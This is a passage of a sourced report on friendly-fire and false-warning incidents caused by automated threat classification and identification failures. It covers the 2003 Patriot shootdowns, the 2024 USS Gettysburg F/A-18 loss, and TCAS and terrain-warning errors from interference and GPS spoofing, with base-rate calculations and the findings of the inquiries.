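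The Patriot crew interrogated the track, received no reply and fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The British Board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed.

### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News reported that US Central Command, which was running the war, was investigating the incident to find procedural changes that would protect both sides.

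It remains unclear how the software had labelled the F-16 and whether the aircraft's transponder was working. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed, without naming a source, that the Patriot crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If that is true, nobody was at the console to veto a shot. It is also uncertain whether the battery would have fired. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock-on as preparation for a launch, but radar tracking does not always lead to one.

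The pilot also made an identification error when he took a genuine radar signal from his own side for an enemy's. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told the newspaper that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may not have known it was a Patriot. Coyle thought the pilot did the right thing.

Other aircrews had similar scares. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that several had to manoeuvre hard and drop chaff, a cloud of material that confuses radar. They also made frantic calls to AWACS, the airborne radar and control aircraft, which had to reach the right battery in time to have it break its lock.

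### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted each target checked again before a battery could fire. According to Hawley, they had units leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could then track and classify a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were near Karbala on their way back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account of what followed. One Patriot battery identified an aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, detected it, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each report made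 the operators more confident in the others. The command post ordered two missiles launched, and Lieutenant Nathan White was killed in his F/A-18.

Hawley disagrees with this account. He writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, said "Bring your launchers to ready" only to prepare them, not to order a launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

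Accounts also differ on what the batteries detected. According to Central Command, the operators mistook a real aircraft for a missile. Hawley gave the same account in 2007, but in 2017 he wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false track with no object behind it. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft instead.

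In a 2008 ruling in the White family's lawsuit against Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, Judge Richard Stearns mentions an Army conclusion that an "electromagnetic anomaly" had affected the battery (*Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*). This is consistent with Hawley's later account but does not prove all of it. If Hawley is right, better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White, because the software was classifying an object that was not there.

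The ruling also sets out Raytheon's arguments, which draw on military letters and briefings but are not findings by the court. According to Raytheon, AWACS was correctly tracking White's aircraft as friendly, but the military had not integrated Patriot with the rest of the air defence network. White may not have switched on his transponder. The tactical director apparently failed to call up further data on the target before firing, and nobody gave a "hold fire" order, which would have made the missiles destroy themselves in flight. Raytheon had an interest in stressing the Army's mistakes, but its claim about the missing link to AWACS is consistent with what the Defense Science Board found about the whole network.

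Even that link might not have been enough, because if the batteries were following a false track, the friendly label on White's real track might not have been attached to it. A lock would have had to block fire near known friendly aircraft as well as at them, and in a crowded sky that could also block shots at real missiles.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board compared nine ballistic missile attacks on areas Patriot protected with about 41,000 coalition sorties. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But with so few missiles among so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier would produce mostly false alarms.

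Suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of missiles and mislabels 1 percent of aircraft as missiles. These rates are illustrative and are not measurements of Patriot. If every sortie gave the classifier one chance to make a mistake, it would correctly flag about 9 missiles and wrongly flag about 410 aircraft:

9 real alarms ÷ (9 real alarms + 410 false alarms) ≈ 2 percent.

An operator who saw the word "missile" would then be looking at a friendly aircraft 98 times out of 100, because threats are a small share of everything the system observes (a low base rate). The classifier already catches nearly every missile, so most of the improvement has to come from mislabelling fewer aircraft.

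| Aircraft labelled as missiles | False alarms in 41,000 sorties | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 410 | 2 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 41 | 18 percent |
| 0.01 percent | about 4 | 68 percent |
| 0.001 percent | fewer than 1 | 96 percent |

For even half the alarms to be real, the classifier could mislabel no more than about one flight in 4,600.

The example leaves out two facts that affect the estimate of 410 in opposite directions. Not every sortie crossed a battery's field of view, which makes 410 too high. But there were about 60 Patriot fire units, and several could see the same aircraft more than once, which would raise the number. The Defense Science Board estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft numbered in the millions, so it thought even very rare failures could kill someone.

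A working IFF check would greatly reduce false alarms. The estimates here assume that the 1 percent error rate describes the classifier before anyone checks for a friendly reply, and that transponders fail independently of the classifier's mistakes. If 1 percent of friendly transponders failed to answer, only about 4 of the 410 mislabelled aircraft would still look hostile, and about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. If 20 percent failed to answer, 82 would still look hostile, and only about one alarm in ten would be real. The Defense Science Board's finding that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" is therefore also relevant to how far a crew could trust a missile label.

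During the war, US Patriot units made 11 engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley's 2007 report gives this as a friendly-fire rate of 18 percent. The share of wrong labels may have been much higher than this share of wrong shots. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had been with a Patriot battery during the war, said it had found evidence that friendly aircraft appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The shootdowns show that the human check can fail, but how often it worked is unclear because nobody has published a count of the false labels that crews rejected or that disappeared before anyone fired.

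The base rate also differs by type of threat. None of the nine Iraqi missiles in the Defense Science Board's count was an anti-radiation missile, and the anti-radiation missile that damaged a Patriot radar came from the American F-16. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. The Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile therefore deserved more suspicion than a ballistic missile warning, even if the software had been equally accurate at recognising both.

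### Where the inquiries put the cause

Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command found the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

The British Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes, because they were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had classified as a missile. It also faulted the classification criteria, the crew's training, the battery's isolation, the missing Mode 1 codes and the planning of the Tornado's route, which had not taken account of where Patriot batteries could fire. The Board said that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification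 and the firing. Tighter classification criteria might also have prevented them, so the transponder can't be treated as the only cause.

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls in Patriot's performance during the war. The first was Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. The second was the weak exchange of information between Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

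In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the Army had reached a point where such losses were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They concluded that designers had automated the work without settling what operators would still have to do or whether people could do it. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully correct the problem and operator training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could.

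Poor training made matters worse. Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions. An Army board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to give to crews with so little training.

Hawley blames automation bias, which he traces to the crews' training. The Army had taught them to react fast and trust the system, and a crew that did not know the system's error rate could hardly adjust its trust to match. Hawley had a stake in this conclusion, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and his findings vindicated him. But the Defense Science Board's task force also reported that operators had learned to trust the software and called for more human control, and it finished its work in June 2004, before Hawley's team gave its first briefing.

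The inquiries therefore suggest different fixes. A cockpit warning might have saved the Tornado but would not have removed a false track near Karbala. A data link might have helped both crews if they had time to use it. Hawley's explanation covers more of the evidence but is harder to test, because almost any operator mistake can be traced to an earlier decision about training or design.

### Why the veto did not save the aircraft

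The human check was weaker than it looked, partly because the operators had little information that the software lacked. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a missile symbol and got no IFF reply, but the missing reply was one of the reasons the software had labeled the aircraft a missile, so it did not confirm the label. Near Karbala, two batteries and a command post agreed, but they were all part of the same system and were sharing their conclusions. A report from AWACS would have been a better check, because it would have come from a different radar.

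The crews also had reason to think hesitating was dangerous, because if the label was right, a missile was about to hit their radar or the troops they were protecting. They had not practised recognising false alarms. Vane described the job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and long, uneventful hours at a console are poor preparation for recognising a false alarm.

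In automatic mode, the system can fire unless an operator intervenes in time. The standby order was meant to reverse this by requiring a person to act before the system could fire. According to Hawley, it failed because preparing to fire and firing had become the same action. A separate firing command after "ready" would have given the tactical director the second look that commanders wanted, although the director might still have fired.

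In the F/A-18 case, the system fired without a separate human decision to launch, which is close to software overriding its operators. But the operators also believed the track was a missile, so the system did not act against their judgement. In the Tornado case, according to the British account, the crew accepted the software's label and launched the missile. Giving people the final decision would not have changed either result unless something had made them doubt the label.

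Requiring human approval for every shot also has a drawback, because ballistic missiles arrive quickly. Despite his criticism, Hawley still thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary against a large salvo that would overwhelm the operators. But automation suited to ballistic missiles need not control shots at everything the software calls a missile. When the software identifies a target as an anti-radiation missile and many friendly aircraft are flying, the rule for firing should be stricter, even if waiting sometimes means losing a radar.

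### What the Army and the RAF changed

After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. According to Hawley, similar limits were still in place in 2017.

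The British changes concerned the IFF transponder. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

The Army developed new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to address many of the faults seen in Iraq. It also tried a Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, so that firing decisions would no longer rest with two people in a van. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. The comparison is apt but only partly reassuring, because the crew of the cruiser Vincennes had such a centre and still misidentified an airliner.

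The Army tested the software and the new arrangement in 2006. Crews again shot at friendly aircraft in the test, and lost tracks, broken network connections and other conditions that could lead to such mistakes were still common. The test could not show how much of this the software caused, because the crews had not reached the required standard in training. Hawley's team nevertheless came under heavy pressure to support the software's conditional release and leave the problems for later.

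By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and accepted that the system could be wrong. Instructors used incidents like those of 2003 to teach trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not made training much longer, and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Tests of new software still produced similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for.

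## Misidentified aircraft and drones, 2024 to 2026

On 22 December 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi forces in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F from USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier it was protecting. The cruiser then fired at a second F/A-18F and narrowly missed. Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived.

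The ships and aircraft had better identification equipment than the forces in Iraq in 2003. Shukla (2026), in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, notes that all of them had Mode 5, the newer encrypted IFF, and Link 16, a data link for sharing positions and identities. Both worked badly on Gettysburg, but the people on watch believed the systems were working. The published findings describe faulty equipment and human mistakes and do not mention forged signals.

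The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not press their objections hard enough. The 152-page report is heavily redacted, and journalists who quote it sometimes disagree on details.

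### A cruiser that missed the rehearsal

Gettysburg was in charge of defending the strike group against aircraft and missiles, while a separate commander aboard Truman controlled the fighters. The two ships had to coordinate closely but had practised little together. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had also cut a ten-day group exercise to two days.

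The carrier's aircrew held a rehearsal briefing before the first strike on Houthi targets, and none of them could recall anyone from the cruiser Gettysburg's air-defence team attending. Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defensive fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand targets over to each other.

The strike aircraft took off at 18:17 UTC on 21 December. The Houthis responded sooner than the crews expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, later said this had surprised him, and he called his superiors that night to voice concern. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

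By 21:51 the strike aircraft were back on the carrier. Two patrols of defensive fighters, their refuelling aircraft and an E-2D radar plane were still in the air. But observers on Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had landed, according to Air Force Times.

### How the friendly signals went missing

In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 faults a day. In the final five hours before it, the IFF failed five times and had to be reset. The crew did not report these failures to the strike group, although its standing orders required every American unit to have working IFF.

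TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults found by the investigation. The display sometimes showed old replies and sometimes showed no Mode 5 replies at all. The system also failed to match replies with the picture from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. An aircraft could therefore answer correctly and still appear on the cruiser's display without a friendly label. In the Tornado case of 2003, the aircraft's transponder had probably failed. A fault at the receiving end is more dangerous because it can leave many friendly aircraft unidentified at once, and none of their crews can detect it.

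Link 16 failed at about 18:15 and came back shortly after 21:00, more than two hours before the shooting. But the investigators also cited a problem with the messages in which each Link 16 user reports its own position and identity. So even with the link working, the cruiser's operators may not have been able to see who was on it.

Radar coverage was also poor. Gettysburg had reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land safely, and restored it only shortly before firing. The E-2D's radar had also malfunctioned. Gaps in coverage can cause a track to lose the identity it was assigned earlier.

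The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown. That is hard to reconcile with the faults listed in the same article, and investigators counted the cruiser's "deficient" IFF and data links among the circumstances of the shootdown.

While the jets were returning, a new watch took over in Gettysburg's combat information centre, where the crew directs the ship's weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning.

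### From "unknown" to "missile"

In Shukla's timeline, Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks at 23:23 UTC. The officer coordinating air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain were involved in the decision to fire. At 23:24 the ship announced by radio that it was engaging and fired the first missile, followed by the second about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts the shots about a minute later, but in both accounts very little time passed between detection and launch.

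The jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". According to the report, as quoted by The Aviationist, the team in the combat information centre "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles". This suggests that people, not a classifier, decided the tracks were missiles. It is less clear whether the software assigned "unknown" automatically or an operator entered it.

In this respect Gettysburg resembles Vincennes more than the Patriot cases, in which the software itself classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. But Gettysburg's software contributed to the mistake by failing to give the operators evidence that the jets were friendly.

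Investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The crew trusted IFF and Link 16 to show any friendly aircraft, so they took the absence of a friendly label as a sign of an enemy. This resembles automation bias, although the published accounts do not describe the crew following a classifier's advice.

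How much the missing reply should have counted depends on two things: how likely the track was to be a missile before anyone checked the IFF, and how often friendly replies failed to appear. Call the first figure *p* and the second *f*, and assume that missiles never send a friendly reply. Then, for a track with no reply:

chance of a missile = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Friendly replies that fail to appear | If the chance of a missile was 10 percent | If it was 50 percent | If it was 90 percent |
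|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 92 percent | 99 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 67 percent | 95 percent |
| All of them | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |

These figures are illustrative, because we can't calculate what share of replies the cruiser missed from a rate of eleven faults a day. In the middle column, an operator with a working IFF can be almost certain that a track that doesn't reply is a missile, but if the IFF has failed, the operator can't infer anything from the lack of a reply.

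The last column shows why an IFF warning alone might not have saved the jet. An operator who believed that all friendly aircraft had landed would have thought a missile very likely from the start. Learning that the IFF was dead would only have brought the operator's estimate back to 90 percent. The operator also needed to know that friendly jets were still in the air.

### The people who had better information

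The first jet was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots, and its crew had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The second was five nautical miles behind it, at 5,000 feet. Two aircraft descending one after the other towards a carrier look like they are coming in to land. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly faster than 300 knots, although attack drones can be slower. According to the report, as quoted by the Washington Times, the operators should have recognised the jets as friendly from "multiple data points".

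Both jets were set up for landing, with their electronic warfare equipment off. The first crew watched the missile leave the cruiser and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi weapon until it turned towards them. The second crew saw the first jet get hit and accelerated away. The missile aimed at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind and exploded in the water.

Others in the strike group also had evidence that something was wrong. At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly forces, on an object that had been called a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." TWZ reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the strike group's commander, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes.

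The strike group worked under "command by negation", in which a subordinate may act unless a superior cancels the action. Software that fires unless an operator vetoes it works the same way, with the software in place of the subordinate. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators found that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot. The launches were about 40 seconds apart, so he would have had to learn of the mistake and give the order almost immediately. The investigation also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. This finding is more plausible if the time includes the preceding hours, when someone could have reported the failing IFF or told Gettysburg which aircraft were still flying.

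Shukla argues that command by negation suits a force whose systems are all working, and that known faults in the IFF and data links called for tighter control. The evidence supports him because people on the carrier had information that the cruiser lacked. Tighter control would have achieved little if the person deciding had the same faulty information as the cruiser.

Another account, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, describes disagreement inside the cruiser. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it months before the Navy released its report and relied on unnamed sources. He claims that one operator on Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage for the helicopter. After the radar picked the jet up again, an operator mistakenly identified it as a missile.

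Eyer also says another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the ship's software. Someone on the carrier announced on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not persist. If Eyer is right, several people identified the jet correctly and the mistaken judgement still prevailed. The official criticism of weak backup is consistent with his account but does not confirm these details.

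| Information about the jet | Where it came from | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No friendly label on the cruiser | Faulty IFF and data links | The Navy's investigation |
| "Unknown" | The software or an operator | The investigation for the label, but its origin is unclear |
| "Anti-ship cruise missile" | The cruiser's crew | The Navy's investigation |
| "Blue tracks" | A display seen by the group's legal officer | The Navy's investigation |
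| Earlier Mode 5 reply | The IFF, read by an operator | Eyer's unnamed sources |
| Identification from radar emissions | An operator, whose report got stuck | Eyer's unnamed sources |

### The finding on the captain's decision

Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. (TWZ quotes "responsible" in place of "reasonable".) The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had constrained him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. He left the command in January 2025.

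This is a demanding standard, because information available on a ship may not reach its captain. The rules of engagement may also have contributed, as they did in the Tornado case. Eyer says the group was under an air-attack warning, which required ships to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. If so, a broken IFF set could make a returning jet a permitted target even if no one misread a signal. But given the finding that several cues pointed to friendly aircraft, the captain's team had grounds to identify the jets even without IFF.

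### What another software check could have added

According to Eyer, Gettysburg's missile system already had a lock that automatically sends a Mode 5 query before any launch and blocks the shot if the target gives a valid reply. Such a lock protects only aircraft whose replies reach the launching ship. If the IFF is faulty, the lock allows the shot, as it would against a missile.

A second classifier using the same IFF replies, data-link messages and interrupted radar track would also have lacked the evidence that the jets were friendly. It could still have used their speed and descent, and it would not have treated all friendly aircraft as landed unless someone had entered that information. But it would have had only a minute or so of fresh radar data, and a program set to require strong evidence might well have returned "unknown". The rule for unknown aircraft would then have determined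 what happened next.

Software could have helped more by checking the equipment. Gettysburg's own log showed repeated IFF failures, so a simple program could have warned the new watch that a missing reply meant very little. The program could also have compared the aircraft launched from Truman with those that had landed. It would have needed information from the carrier, but someone could have passed on a short list by voice even with Link 16 down.

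If an operator did receive a valid reply earlier, as Eyer claims, software might also have preserved the aircraft's identity across the radar gap by predicting where it would reappear. At 300 knots a jet covers five nautical miles a minute, so after a ten-minute gap it could be anywhere within 50 nautical miles of its last position. A program that attached the old label too readily might mark a real missile as a friend. It would be safer to leave the track as "unknown" and show the operator that a known friend could be in the area.

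Any such warning would have helped only if it changed what the crew did. One possible rule would require the crew to check by voice with the carrier before firing at an unknown track while the IFF was unreliable. The check would have taken some seconds, and that delay would have been risky on a night with real cruise missiles in the air. The rule could make an exception for tracks moving too fast to be aircraft preparing to land.

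A second ship can provide an independent check only if it does not have the same fault. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem found after the shootdown affected the fleet generally, not only cruisers. A second Aegis ship might therefore have missed the same replies and appeared to confirm Gettysburg's picture. The Navy said it had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. It also started 15 training initiatives, which address problems that software repairs cannot fix, such as an operator not repeating an objection that went unheard.

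### Tower 22 and the F-15Es over Kuwait

In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. Early press reports said that the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning to base. That would be a miss, the opposite of the error on Gettysburg. This explanation was not an official finding, so the case is weak evidence about how operators judge drones.

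Two drones arriving at about the same time would have been enough to cause the reported confusion, even without a forged signal. If that is what happened, software could have helped by labeling a drone "friend" only if it sent a valid reply or matched the returning drone's reported position, not merely because the defenders were expecting one. With both of those missing, the software could only have labeled the drone "unknown", and the defenders would still have had to decide whether to fire at what might be their own drone. If the defenders never detected the attacking drone, there was no track to classify, and they needed better sensors more than better software.

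In March 2026 the US Air Force lost three F-15Es over Kuwait. Press reports said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on them. Even if that is correct, it does not explain why the pilot took them for enemies, or whether a missing, misread or forged signal played any part. But if a fighter fired, that affects which safeguards are relevant, because a fighter pilot has to identify a target using onboard equipment, information from controllers and sometimes his or her own eyes. A classifier on the same fighter would share any fault in its IFF. A current list of allied flights, sent from outside the aircraft, could provide a separate check if it arrived before the pilot fired.

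## False collision and terrain warnings in airliners

An airliner has two warning systems that pilots must normally obey within seconds. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a command to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) issues a command to climb when the aircraft seems about to fly into the ground. Like the military systems, both assess whether something is a threat, but the crew responds by manoeuvring instead of firing. TCAS relies on the other aircraft's transponder, while TAWS relies heavily on satellite navigation, which is now jammed and spoofed every day near war zones.

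### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS interrogates nearby transponders about once a second, without help from the ground. Like a military interrogator, it calculates the other aircraft's distance from the timing of the reply, which also contains the altitude. TCAS can measure direction only roughly, so it never orders a turn. It works out how urgent the threat is from the distance and how fast the distance is shrinking:

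time to closest approach ≈ distance ÷ closing speed

Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 960 knots, so they are 35 seconds from meeting when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart. At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a resolution advisory at about this point if it also predicts that the two will pass at nearly the same height. The advisory orders the crew to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. A traffic advisory, which only tells the crew to look for the other aircraft, comes up to 13 seconds earlier. Both advisories come later at low altitude, where aircraft routinely fly closer together. Two aircraft converging very slowly could be dangerously close while still minutes from meeting, so TCAS also applies a minimum distance.

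If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. Pilots should respond within about five seconds, usually by climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. On some Airbus models the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre itself.

TCAS measures the distance to another aircraft itself, so a false satellite position in that aircraft does not affect the measurement. But it uses the altitude given in the other aircraft's reply, and it cannot check that altitude or confirm that the reply came from an aircraft.

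### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss controller responsible for both was working two consoles alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled part of his conflict-warning system and his main telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

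Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller could not see these orders and repeated his instruction to the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction but kept descending, while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

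At Überlingen, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. The controller's instruction would probably have worked too if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev was about 1,100 feet below its original altitude when they collided. They collided because one crew followed the software and the other followed the controller. The accident shows that both crews need the same rule, but it does not prove that TCAS judges conflicts better than a controller. A good reason to choose TCAS is that its two units coordinate their orders, whereas the controller was speaking to one crew without knowing what the other had been told to do.

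The German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS, which it treated as an additional aid. The same problem had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier, when one Japan Airlines crew followed a controller's mistaken instruction to descend and another crew followed a TCAS order to descend. About 100 people were injured when one of the aircraft swerved to avoid the other.

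### The rule after Überlingen

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, clarified the rule in 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports that it is following one, the controller must not instruct the aircraft to change its path until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

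The main exception to following a TCAS order is when the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft. Stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings therefore take priority over TCAS. American guidance also lets a crew depart from the order if it definitely has the conflicting aircraft in sight and can keep clear of it. This is risky because, at night or in busy airspace, the pilot may be looking at a different aircraft from the one that triggered the order. In some circumstances, such as after an engine failure that leaves the aircraft unable to climb as ordered, crews may also set TCAS to give only traffic advisories.

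None of these exceptions lets a crew ignore an order merely because they suspect it is false. The pilot formally decides whether to follow a TCAS order, but the rule makes the order almost as binding as if the system could override the pilot.

### Warnings of aircraft that were not there

On 1 March 2025, crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received TCAS alerts about aircraft that did not exist, and some abandoned their landings. *Legislators Question Alleged Counter-Drone System Misuse Near D.C.*, an article in Flying, reports that the alerts reached Coast Guard aircraft as well as commercial flights. Shepardson's *Navy's Counter-Drone Trials Uncover Flawed Cockpit Alerts*, a reworded copy of a Reuters story, reports that at least twelve flights were affected.

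Pilots in Washington had a recent reason to take any traffic warning seriously. A month before the alerts, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. TCAS had given the airliner's crew only a traffic advisory, because it does not issue resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a sudden descent could be fatal.

Shepardson (2025) reports in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Senator Ted Cruz later attributed the false alerts to counter-drone testing by the Secret Service and the Navy. Cruz told a Senate hearing that the Navy had used the same frequency band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. FlightGlobal reports that Chris Rocheleau, the acting head of the FAA, confirmed this account.

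The Secret Service denied testing such equipment on that date, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. But House Transportation Committee Democrats wrote in a letter that the FAA had determined the Secret Service operated its counter-drone system outside the agreed requirements. Both statements could be true, since an agency can operate equipment without testing it. The official explanation is fairly strong evidence of where the interference came from, but it doesn't show how the interference produced phantom aircraft. Jamming would normally hide real aircraft, so the receivers may have accepted some of the signals as transponder replies. There is no sign that anyone meant to deceive the airliners.

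The alerts also drew attention to a warning that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had issued six weeks earlier. The warning, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, describes two weaknesses in versions 7.1 and earlier of the system. One is that TCAS relies on inputs it cannot authenticate, so false signals could make nonexistent aircraft appear. The other could let an outsider change a setting and stop TCAS from issuing resolution advisories. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* reports that the university's researchers had triggered false collision alerts and disabled a critical function in certified equipment of the kind that airliners carry.

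This proves that an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out against an airliner. OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in flight operations, found no indication that anyone had exploited the second weakness, and judged that doing so would take considerable expertise. It says operators can fix that weakness by upgrading the transponder or switching to ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system. An attack using the first weakness would create a phantom aircraft and trigger a warning that the pilots and the controller could report, but one using the second would disable the system, so pilots would hear nothing, just as they do when there is no danger.

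### How a false position produces a terrain warning

Older ground-proximity warning systems use a radio altimeter, which measures the aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. This works well over gently rising ground but gives little warning of a cliff ahead. The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) adds a look-ahead function, which compares the aircraft's position, altitude and path with a stored terrain map. It can warn of a mountain about half a minute before impact, usually with a spoken order to pull up.

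If spoofing shifts the calculated position 50 miles, from the sea to a mountain range, the look-ahead function finds high ground in front of an aircraft that is still over water. The terrain map and the calculation may both be correct, but TAWS is applying them to the wrong place. Spoofing can also falsify altitude. Some units combine satellite altitude with pressure altitude, so an aircraft cruising at 37,000 feet can get a terrain warning even though no mountain reaches 30,000 feet.

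The problem can also continue after the aircraft leaves the spoofed area. In a summary of its 2024 findings published by ICAO, OPSGROUP names the degraded terrain warning as its greatest safety concern and says that the system may not work correctly even after satellite reception returns. IATA, the airlines' trade association, found in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, based on a sample of about 370,000 flights. An aircraft may therefore meet spoofing at cruising altitude, where a false terrain warning is easy to recognise, and still have a faulty warning system when it descends towards mountains.

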